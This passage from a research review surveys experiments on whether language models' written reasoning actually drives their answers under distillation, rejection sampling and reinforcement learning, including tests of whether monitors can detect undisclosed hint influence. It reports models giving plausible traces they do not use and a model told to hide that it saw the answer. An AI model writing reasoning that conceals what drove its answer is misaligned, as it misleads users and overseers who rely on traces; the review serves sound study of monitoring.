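The original reason for showing the writer the answer still holds. Hard problems are valuable, and answer-blind sampling loses many of them. Lee and colleagues recreated the STaR recipe by taking Qwen3-8B's answer-blind traces and adding hinted traces only for the problems it had failed. A student trained on this mixture, 46% of which was hinted traces, scored 91.2 on MATH-500, against 95.2 with the answer-blind traces alone, so the extra problems did not make up for the damage. GPT-J may have gained from hints in 2022 because its accuracy was so low to begin with. It solved 3.1% of GSM8K with worked examples but no fine-tuning.

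Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, use hints more sparingly. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, first attempts the problem alone. If it fails, they find the step in the first third of the trace where its uncertainty jumps most, go back one step, and give a hint there, so that the reasoning before that point stays answer-blind. They also use traces written with the answer in view from the start, and filter both kinds with a ratio calculated at each step:

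suspicion = how surprising the step is ÷ how uncertain the right answer still is after it

A step scores high if it is unexpected given the steps before it and makes the answer nearly certain, as in "Since the reference answer is 36, the final answer is 36". Zhang, Yan and colleagues exclude the last two steps, because the answer appears there in sound traces too. They rank the traces by their highest-scoring step and discard, for example, the top fifth.

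They report better results than training on the teacher's unaided correct traces, including a version with the same sampling budget. The method also adds harder problems and introduces them in stages, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter alone. The students included Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained to reason at length and so had less of that ability to lose than Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-8B. Still, the filter is well targeted, because an unexplained answer near the start of a trace should score high on suspicion, and traces with early answers did the most damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

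## Controlled experiments with another model's reasoning and with wrong reasoning

Lee and colleagues also found that training on traces written by a model that had seen the answer does harm in programming, where every trace they kept led to code that passed its tests. A model that writes traces without seeing the answer avoids that problem, but its traces can still be wrong or in a style the student has never used. Researchers have deliberately introduced these flaws into training traces, which helps show whether students use the content of the traces they imitate.

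In an early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned three models on maths, common-sense and medical questions, then ran versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests. After training on the common-sense set or one of the medical sets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct more often kept its answer when they cut its trace short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed. But every set except the maths one paired questions with bare answers, without worked steps. Such training rewards answering directly, so lower reliance on the trace is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the effect of imitating traces. In one example, the fine-tuned Llama model wrote nearly the same sentence at every step, noting that the patient's eye pain was serious, so cutting the trace short would remove nothing the answer could need.

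### Incorrect traces with correct answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used questions whose reasoning traces a program can write and check. Each trace gives the type of question and then quotes the facts that answer it. One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed at Haigazian University. The correct trace gives the type as "during" and quotes the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make an incorrect trace, the program picked a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right final answer.

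They fine-tuned two small models on each version, and also on answers with no trace. The table gives the share of right answers on CoTemp (questions about overlapping events), MARCO (real search queries with web passages) and bAbI (simple reading puzzles):

| Student and test | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
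| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on incorrect traces still answered well. On the Hasratyan question, the Llama student quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then gave the correct answer, the museum.

Correct traces were also rare among right answers. On MARCO, 2.5% of questions got a right answer with a correct trace, and 32.7% got a right answer with a wrong trace. On bAbI, the figures were 22.6% and 71.5%. The bAbI figures almost certainly describe a student trained on correct traces, because students trained on incorrect ones never quoted the right facts on that set. So even a student trained only on correct traces usually gave a right answer with a wrong trace. Some of those traces may be only slightly wrong. The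 Qwen student trained on correct traces labelled the Hasratyan question "equal" instead of "during" but quoted the right job.

The choice of tasks explains much of this. In five of the six rows, training on answers alone did about as well as training on correct traces, or better, so the students barely needed a trace. Students trained on incorrect traces also didn't reliably write incorrect ones themselves. On CoTemp, the Llama student trained on incorrect traces quoted the right fact 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the one trained on correct traces. On MARCO, students trained on incorrect traces quoted the right passage more often than the others did. Only bAbI gives a clean contrast between correct and incorrect traces, and it is also the dataset where training on answers alone worked best.

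The training data would also teach a student to ignore its trace. When the trace quotes the wrong job and the answer is always the right one, a student that took its answer from the trace would have a high loss on every example. It could lower the loss only by getting the answer from the question. Bhambri and colleagues therefore show that imitation can make a student's answers independent of its traces when the answers in the training examples don't follow from the traces. This is a weaker result than showing that ordinary imitation does so.

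### Traces that belong to another problem

A better test needs a task where traces clearly help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and expands the one with the lowest estimated total distance. Each line of a trace either adds a cell to the list or marks one as explored, and gives the cell's distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. A program can replay the trace and flag any illegal operation.

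Researchers trained three models on 500,000 mazes: one with only the correct path, one with the correct A\* trace before the path, and one with a trace swapped in from another maze before the path. A swapped trace looks like a normal search but describes a different maze with a different start and goal. On new mazes of the same kind, the path-only model found a valid path 10.0% of the time, the correct-trace model 79.9%, and the swapped-trace model 83.3%. None of the traces the swapped-trace model produced was valid for the maze it was solving.

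On a second kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. The model trained on swapped traces also did better on caves carved by a random walk, solving 95.4% compared with 62.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same kinds of data.

Training with some kind of trace raised accuracy by about 70 points, so this result, unlike the question-answering one, can't be explained by traces not mattering for the task. Yet the information about the maze in the trace seems to have contributed nothing. The extra tokens, whatever they are, may help by giving the model more passes in which to work on the maze. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from a row of dots, but their model hadn't been trained to use dots. Alternatively, the traces may help only during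 training. Even a swapped trace follows the rules of movement on a grid, so predicting it could teach the model about neighbouring cells and distances. Forcing the swapped-trace model to answer without a trace would distinguish between these explanations, because accuracy should drop sharply only if the first is right.

If the first explanation is right, the usual tests could give conflicting results for this model. Deleting the trace would change the answer, which would suggest that the model relies on it, but replacing it with a trace from yet another maze might leave the answer unchanged. The tokens would help the model find the path, but a reader would learn nothing from them about how it did so.

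The model trained on correct traces looks much better than the paper's conclusions suggest. On mazes like its training mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a fully valid trace, even though one illegal operation among thousands of tokens fails the whole trace. Validity was 81.1% for the model trained on random walls. In a separate experiment that varied search length, validity fell to 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Part of that drop would occur even at a constant error rate, because longer traces have more places to go wrong. An invalid step also doesn't show that the model ignored its trace.

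Accuracy fell when a small share of the traces was swapped, rose again as the share grew, and matched or beat the original when all of them were swapped. A companion paper from the same group, *Position* (2025), suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than meaning. That describes the change in accuracy but doesn't explain why consistency would help. Another set of arithmetic experiments suggests a reason.

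### When skipping the written step pays

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sums with one written step. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96. A typical example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

They then corrupted some of the training examples. In some, they replaced a number in the question with a random one, and in others they replaced the first number of the written step (here the 18). They left the final answer unchanged. If 18 becomes 50, the example reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96. A model that works from the written step would wrongly predict 31, while one that works from the question would correctly predict 96.

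A model is right about as often as the input it relies on, either the reasoning step or the question, is uncorrupted. If 1% of questions and 10% of steps are corrupted, a model that follows the step is about 90% accurate, and one that skips it and relies on the question is about 99% accurate. When the step and the question disagree, the question is right about 91% of the time.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the trained model relied on its written step by swapping in a random number and counting how often the model's most probable answer stayed the same. They also measured how often the model gave the right answer after writing a wrong step. Both rates stayed near zero while the noise in the written steps was low, but rose sharply once that noise passed a threshold. The threshold was higher when the questions were noisier.

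The result with no noise is the most relevant to ordinary imitation. A model trained only on clean examples used the step to get the answer, although it could also have reached zero loss by working directly from the question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since working from the step takes one operation instead of two. When they made the first step harder, so that skipping required three operations, more noise was needed before models began to skip.

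Behaviour also changed during training. With 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, the model first learned the format, then followed the written step. Next came a mixed phase in which it was confident if the question and the step agreed, but spread its prediction over nearly all the numbers if they didn't. In the end it skipped the step. Other noise levels stopped the progression earlier:

| Questions corrupted | Steps corrupted | Behaviour at the end of training |
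|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skips the written step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed, uncertain when the two disagree |
| 10% | 1% | Follows the written step |

This may explain the maze results. If a few traces are swapped, a model that follows its trace is sometimes misled, but one that ignores it loses useful information. If all the traces are swapped, their content is no help, and the model can learn to work from the maze alone. This explanation is speculative because the maze models are much larger and Valmeekam and colleagues did not measure reliance in this way.

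The noise in these sums also resembles a real flaw in filtered training data. A filter that checks only the final answer removes wrong answers and leaves wrong steps in place, so training on the filtered data rewards a student model for ignoring the steps. But the student can ignore them only if it can answer directly. Competition problems are harder to answer directly, so the same share of wrong steps should reduce the student's reliance on its reasoning less there.

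*The Kinetics of Reasoning* appears to report that longer training has the opposite effect. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities, each with 20 numerical attributes. In the comparison task, the model reads the names of three to five entities and an attribute, writes each entity's value, and then picks the highest or lowest. In the sorting task, it ranks the entities. The test questions used entities that had appeared in training only in single facts, not in comparisons or rankings.

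The researchers measured unfaithfulness as the share of outputs with a right answer minus the share in which both the answer and the whole trace were right. This gap peaked midway through training and then closed. On harder questions, the peak was larger and the gap closed later. The researchers interpret the peak as a phase in which the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the written procedure.

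The gap can also appear when the model takes no shortcut. Suppose the true heights are 65 for Alice, 72 for Bob and 68 for Chloe, and the model writes 65, 70 and 68. It then correctly answers that Bob is the tallest. This counts as unfaithful, yet the answer follows from the trace and may depend on it entirely. Guessing also adds to the gap, because a model that picks one of three names at random is right a third of the time. In the sorting task, the researchers gave partial credit for the answer but none for a partly correct trace, which widens the gap. A test that altered the written heights midway through training would show whether the model was using them.

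The two studies also used different data. The traces in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* contained no deliberate errors, so following them always led to the right answer, and more practice made the model better at writing them. Wang and colleagues found that when the steps were less reliable than the questions, longer training made models more likely to skip the steps. With clean traces, their models still followed the steps when training ended.

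### Traces that end in the wrong answer

In all of these experiments, all or most of the final answers in the training data were right. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, instead tested training on unaltered traces that ended in wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems. About 22,000 traces ended in the right answer and 26,000 in a wrong one. They fine-tuned several models on each set. Models trained only on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of models trained only on right-answer traces, and improved 94.7% as much over the untrained model. On science, coding and general questions, the two groups' scores differed by about a point.

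Students learned to solve some of the problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on its own training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on traces with wrong answers, and to 36.4% after training on traces with correct ones, so it apparently did not memorise the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn habits such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going. In support, they found that models also improve after training on problems they could already solve, and that 500 problems with 128 sampled traces each work as well as 16,000 problems with four each.

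However, a trace with a wrong answer may be mostly correct, since a single slip near the end of a sound derivation can make the answer wrong. The set of failures also contains more hard problems, because a problem that Qwen3-4B never solved appears only there, and hard problems may be better training material. Errors in the traces could therefore do some harm despite the near-tie.

*Shape of Thought* provides the missing comparison. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on traces from a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family and on human-written solutions, and tested it on MATH-500:

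| Training traces | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17% |
| Human-written solutions, reworded by the larger model | 20% |
| Larger model, right answers | 23% |
| Larger model, wrong answers | 19% |
| Right answers, with 25% wholly flawed traces mixed in | 18% |
| Right answers, with 50% wholly flawed traces mixed in | 14% |
| Wholly flawed traces only | 8% |

The wholly flawed traces came from asking the larger model to reason badly, which produced invented formulas and false lemmas. Both these traces and the ordinary failures end in wrong answers, and both were equally easy for the student to predict at the start of training. Yet the student scored 19% after training on the ordinary failures and 8% after training on the wholly flawed traces, compared with 12% with no training or worked examples. The main difference between the two sets is the quality of the reasoning,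 so the student must have learned some of the content, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the form of a trace matters.

The reasoning in ordinary failures was much sounder. The researchers read ten of the larger model's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They found fundamental flaws in four of ten right-answer traces. In one of those, the model double-counted the ways to choose a student's courses and still arrived at the correct total of nine. These samples are tiny, but they show that you can learn little about the steps by checking the answer. Correctness mattered more in the Countdown puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to hit a target exactly. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% after training on successful traces and 16% after training on failed ones.

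Training on the wrong-answer traces gave higher scores than training on correct human solutions, both on MATH-500 (19% against 17%) and on GSM8K, where Gemma-2-2B scored 40% against 29%. The researchers attribute this to how much the human text differs from the student's own. Rewording the human text supports that explanation, since it preserved the solutions and still raised scores, with a larger gain for Gemma-2-9B (from 30% to 37%). But rewording barely changed how predictable the text was for the student, lowering its perplexity from 4.00 to 3.87. The larger model that did the rewording may also have made the steps clearer, despite an instruction to add no details.

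All of these figures measure final answers, and traces can get worse while answers get better. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of a model distilled on medical reasoning, examined the model's reasoning steps on 784 questions that it answered correctly both before and after distillation. Among steps that the audit could classify as right or wrong, the share of wrong ones rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On questions that both versions answered wrongly, it rose from 49.4% to 74.8%. These error rates don't establish whether the stated reasoning produced the answer, because a wrong step may be irrelevant to the conclusion or a later step may correct it. In either case, a doctor who trusts the trace would be misled.

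### Planted mistakes

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible remedy for exposure bias, which is to plant mistakes in the training traces and show the student how to fix them. The experiments used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

1. They wrote correct step-by-step solutions and left 80% of them alone.
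2. In the rest, they planted between one and four errors, such as a missed carry.
3. After each error they added the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.
4. They trained the model to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error itself.

On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than 5 points compared with training on clean solutions. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

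The students had learned to spot planted errors but rarely spotted the errors that models like them make. Wu and colleagues tested this by cutting solutions off just after the first mistake and letting the student continue. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku, but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. For Gemma-3-1B on multiplication, the rates were 83% and 20%.

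The planted errors were realistic. For at least 95% of the multiplication errors that models made by themselves, the program that planted errors produced the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 attempts. A likely explanation is that the student can detect a planted error because it differs from what the student would have calculated, whereas checking its own error by the same computation gives the same wrong number.

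In some outputs, the stated reasoning is plainly decoupled from the computation. On multiplication, Qwen recognised 78% of the clean-trained version's errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original mistake. When a student model writes that it made a mistake and then writes the same wrong number, the admission has had no effect on the calculation, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had rechecked its work.

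Wu and colleagues argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning succeeds at teaching self-correction, since it trains on the student's own errors. They did not train any model with reinforcement learning, so they rely on other people's results for the comparison. Their experiment does show that you can't always tell from a text's wording whether it is off-policy, because the same wrong step relates differently to the student's computation depending on whether the student made it.

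### Learning to write like another model

In most of these experiments, the student trained on traces about the task it later faced. In May 2026, researchers instead fine-tuned a range of models on another model's replies to Alpaca's everyday requests, then gave each student 200 questions from each of four tests. Scores mostly held steady on MMLU, where the answer is a single token, and on a test of following instructions. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, especially on the harder problems. The size of the drop varied widely between student-teacher pairs. Removing the few simple maths questions from the Alpaca data made no difference.

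The researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts a style of reasoning it isn't good at. By style they mean a model's habits in working through a problem, such as how it divides up the steps, when it checks them and how it lays them out. For example, Qwen models normally set out maths with LaTeX and headings, but they stop after training on replies from a small Llama model. Reinforcement learning taught each model to reason in its own style, and the model may have had little practice in any other.

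They tested this explanation against three others. One was that the student imitates a weaker teacher's lack of ability. But Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A regression across the student-teacher pairs also predicted a substantial drop even when teacher and student have equal ability.

The evidence counts against a second explanation, that more surprising text disturbs the weights more. The student's perplexity on the teacher's text predicted the damage only weakly, and training on lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher did much less harm even though the lists were more surprising. These results also count against using perplexity to measure distance from the student, as *Shape of Thought* does.

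The third rival explanation is that fine-tuning on another model's text adds noise to the weights. To test this, the researchers trained each student model on an even mixture of its own replies and the teacher's, with a label in the prompt marking the source. The students did maths as well as before when given the label for their own replies, but worse when given the teacher's label. Noise in the weights would have made them worse under both labels. One exception was Llama-70B, which got worse under both when the researchers updated all of its weights instead of training a small add-on.

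The best evidence for the style explanation is that the damage is easy to reverse. A small amount of further training on chat replies that the student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its maths score. These replies had nothing to do with the test problems, so a student that had lost the ability to do maths could hardly have relearned it from them. Sampling up to 64 answers per olympiad problem also narrowed, but did not close, the gap between the trained and untrained student. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems reversed the damage less reliably.

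Training models on their own text in an odd style did little harm. The researchers told models to talk like a pirate, then trained them on the resulting text with that instruction removed. Scores barely fell except on the instruction-following test, which penalises some of the pirate mannerisms. This narrows the hypothesis, because pirate talk is surely an unfamiliar style too. Either the harm comes from unfamiliar habits of reasoning rather than an unfamiliar style, or the pirate style never carried over to maths problems.

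Length is another possible cause, and it was not among the rival explanations. A student model that has learned to write brief chat replies may write out fewer steps on a maths problem, and so do less computation. Restoring its old style would also restore the length.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that training Qwen3-8B on answer-blind maths traces from two other model families lowered its score by only one or two points. Those teachers wrote long derivations like the ones the student already wrote, while a chat reply contains hardly any derivation to imitate. Training on another model's reasoning therefore need not do much harm if the student can reason the way that model does.

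The implications of the lost accuracy for faithfulness are less clear. Scores fell on tasks where the model has to write out its working and mostly held where it answers at once, as one would expect if the answers depend on the trace. A model that ignored its trace would lose no accuracy by writing a worse one. But the same drop could occur if the student had stopped using its trace. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with a trace and 40% without one, and solves 60% after training on foreign text. It may be relying on worse traces, or it may be ignoring its traces more often and falling back on direct answers.

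One experiment favours the first reading. The researchers started the trained student's reply with text the untrained student had written for the same problem, then let the trained student continue. Accuracy recovered quickly as they supplied more of this text. Llama models given the same openings improved much more slowly, so the openings did not simply give away the solution. A student that had stopped using its trace should have gained little from a better opening. The foreign style seems to have made these students' reasoning worse without stopping their answers from depending on that reasoning.

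## Training experiments that select a model's own reasoning by its answers

On-policy selection trains a model on reasoning it wrote itself, but still rewards a right answer however the model reached it. In theory, this should make the model derive its answers more often on tasks where shortcuts usually fail, and less often on tasks it can answer without a reasoning trace. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much models relied on their stated reasoning, or whether they disclosed what influenced their answers, before and after such training. They therefore test the theory more directly than most imitation studies, which measured accuracy.

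### Forty tasks before and after reinforcement learning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and grades. The tasks include rotating matrices, sorting words and solving small Sudokus. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They chose tasks that the model could sometimes solve and trained on 20,000 examples of each.

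Their first score, *causal importance*, is a graded version of Lanham and colleagues' cutting test. They cut the trace after each token k and record p(k), the probability that the model gives to its own final answer at that point. They then compare p(k) with p(T), the probability after the full trace:

causal importance = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Here it compares two coins that land heads with probabilities p(k) and p(T). If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 from the start, the score is zero. If it gives 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 0.99 afterwards, the score is about 0.18, out of a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

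The second score, *sufficiency*, tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word, then ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining text, once with the question in view and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both readings give the same answer and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

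RLVR lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both figures are a little under half, so they don't show a general decline, but they do show that a developer can't count on RLVR to improve either property. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace hardly affected the answer. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them, as one would expect if selection stays close to the starting model. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

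To test whether the low-scoring traces contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one trained with a trace. On the other tasks, the model trained with a trace was 18 points more accurate. This is good support for the theory that RLVR left the trace unused mainly on tasks the model could learn to do without one.

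Some idle traces are harmless. When Llama-3.2-3B learned futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its trace shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's instructions. A monitor learns nothing from that trace, but nobody would mistake it for an explanation. On a matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces turned into partial restatements of the instructions. The worrying traces are plausible plans that the model writes but doesn't use.

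Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. That threshold is a rough summary of 40 tasks, and one result falls slightly below it. On the hardest competition problems in MATH, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Hard math problems are difficult to answer directly, so this result also fits the theory. Across the 40 tasks, however, the size of the accuracy gain predicted the change in sufficiency but not the change in causal importance.

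### Starting from a few teacher traces

The same study contains the most direct test so far of how a teacher's text affects reliance. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero and had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, solve examples of them without seeing the answers. They prompted it to write clear intermediate steps that another student could learn from. They then fine-tuned the small model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces, leaving the final answers out of the training loss, and ran RLVR as before.

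| Teacher traces before RLVR | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 0.3 with no teacher traces to between 0.5 and 0.63 in the runs with more of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved similarly on both scores.

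The model that first imitated a teacher's reasoning relied on what it wrote, while the model trained only by selection for its own right answers wrote reasoning that had little effect on those answers. This is evidence against the idea that imitating another model's reasoning generally makes a student's traces decorative, since causal importance would then have stayed low or fallen. Two examples can't teach much about eight kinds of puzzle, so they probably showed the student a way of working, such as writing out the matrix after every operation, which RLVR could then reinforce because it led to right answers. Selection can only amplify what the student already writes, and before imitating the teacher, the student had rarely written useful steps for these tasks.

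This result may not fully extend to ordinary distillation, because the experiment left the answer out of imitation training. Developers usually train on both the trace and the answer, so a student can lower its loss by learning to answer straight from the question. It's hard to say which way the omission biases the result, because training on answers can also teach a weak student to use the trace.

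The choice of tasks is a more serious limit, because scores were already near zero and the experiment could detect a rise in reliance but hardly a fall. It therefore couldn't show whether imitation would damage reliance in a student that already used its traces. The teacher was also told to make its reasoning easy to check, which is not how developers usually collect traces. The experiment didn't include a comparison with traces the student wrote under the same instructions, so the benefit may come from the explicit steps rather than the teacher.

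Finally, these scores are for the model after both imitation and RLVR, so they are evidence for a short period of imitation before selection over selection alone, but they don't show how imitation alone compares with selection alone. In some released models, reliance appears to drop when RLVR follows supervised fine-tuning.

### Filtering a model's own traces

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simpler form of selection, and an early study allows a comparison that its authors did not emphasise. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted to raise reliance by choosing training traces for it. They gave every trace a score between 0 and 1 based on Lanham and colleagues' cutting test, with higher scores for traces whose early cuts left the final answer less probable. They then fine-tuned two models on different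 selections of their own traces and scored the results:

| Model and test | Before | All own traces | Only traces with right answers | Only the highest-scoring traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, algebra | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, logic | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, common misconceptions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, algebra | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
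| Llama-3-8B, logic | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, common misconceptions | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, so few of these differences mean much individually. Training on traces selected by score beat training on all the traces in four of the six rows, by 0.01 to 0.04. Ley and colleagues concluded that the gains were marginal and did not carry over from one dataset to another.

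The column for right answers is more relevant here because it shows the effect of ordinary rejection sampling. This training made no statistically significant difference from the starting model on any of the six tests, but it gave lower reliance than training on all of the model's own traces on five of them. A plausible reason for the lower reliance is that the filter discards the questions the model fails, which are often the ones where it most needs a trace.

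The score may be unreliable, however. Llama-3-8B got its highest score on the logic questions, 0.65, after training on questions and answers without reasoning, but Lobo and colleagues found that similar training tended to reduce the same model's reliance on its reasoning traces.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested rejection sampling with a different measure. A large model reads a finished trace and lists, for every step, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to justify it. The student model then predicts the tokens of each step under different conditions:

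- with all the earlier steps in view,
- with only the supporting steps in view,
- with none of the earlier steps in view.

(The question is always there, as are the earlier tokens of the step itself.) Let D₁ be the KL divergence between the first and second sets of predictions, added up over the trace, and D₂ the divergence between the second and third. Then

unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

The unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's dependence on its earlier text that the stated logic does not account for. In one example, a model found the area of a circle by rearranging an equation, completing the square, reading off the radius and squaring it. D₁ was 6.5 and D₂ was 133, so unfaithfulness was 4.7%. When the prompt gave the model the answer and told it not to mention this, the score rose to 17.2%, although the written derivation was still correct.

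The measure can respond to hidden information, but it does not test whether a model relies on its earlier steps. If a model ignored those steps and worked everything out from the question, D₁ and D₂ would both be small, and their ratio could take almost any value. D₁ may also reflect harmless habits, such as reusing notation from an unrelated step.

For rejection sampling, Liu and colleagues drew one response to each training problem, kept it if the answer was right, and fine-tuned the model once on what remained. They also measured *inefficiency*, the share of the model's dependence that goes into steps that never lead to the answer. Both scores are percentages:

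| Model and test | Unfaithfulness before | Unfaithfulness after | Inefficiency before | Inefficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 17.3 ± 0.6 | 19.8 ± 0.7 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 22.1 ± 0.7 | 22.1 ± 0.7 | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH | 19.3 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 0.6 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.9 ± 0.7 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4 ± 0.8 | 22.0 ± 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

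The ± figures are standard errors. In the first row, the score after training ranged from 18.8 to 19.8 across three learning rates, so the rise is small but probably real for that model on that test. It did not recur elsewhere. Three of the other scores stayed flat, and the largest change in the table, the fall for Ministral-3-3B, is evidence in favour of selection.

These mixed results make sense if correctness and faithfulness are nearly unrelated. Liu and colleagues found no consistent difference in unfaithfulness between right and wrong answers, and filtering by answer can only favour a property that right answers have more often. Inefficiency rose more consistently, in all five rows, though some of the increases are within the margin of error. Answer-based selection keeps pointless steps along with useful ones, so it doesn't discourage them.

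They also tried a combined method that deletes the steps that don't lead to the answer and adds a loss term that trains the model to predict each step from its supporting steps alone. At the lowest learning rate, unfaithfulness stayed at about 17 on MATH, compared with 18.8 after standard selection, but at the highest rate the method had no advantage. The loss term made almost no difference without the deletions. The combined method starts from the same right-answer traces as standard selection, so the improvement comes from how they trained on those traces, not from stricter selection. Another model chose which steps to delete, so the one variant that kept unfaithfulness near its starting level used rewritten traces.

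### Disclosure during reinforcement learning

Some of the evidence on disclosure looks better for selection than the evidence on reliance does. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) both reported that traces became more informative early in reinforcement learning, before the improvement levelled off or reversed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) investigated when this happens.

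They ran RLVR for 800 steps on Qwen3-4B and on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, with separate runs for maths, code, science, instruction-following and mixtures of these. The reward covered only correctness and format. They tested disclosure with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or what looked like leaked grading code, and gave the traces to a larger monitor model. Their score combines how often the monitor recognises a hint's influence with how rarely it raises a false alarm:

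monitorability = detection rate × √(clearance rate without a hint × clearance rate when the model ignored the hint)

The clearance rate is the share of traces in which the monitor correctly reports no influence. The detection rate corrects for cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. If the monitor detects 60% of influenced answers and clears 90% of each kind of uninfluenced answer, the score is 0.54.

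| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures are averages over both models and several tests. The early gain is the best score from the first 300 steps minus the starting score, so random variation alone would produce a small gain. The 0.06 gain for science is therefore hard to interpret, and science training clearly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on some tests. The gains for instruction-following and mixed data look more substantial. In the instruction-following tasks, a program checks whether a reply satisfies stated constraints, so the model has to attend to details of the prompt. This may make it more likely to mention a hint.

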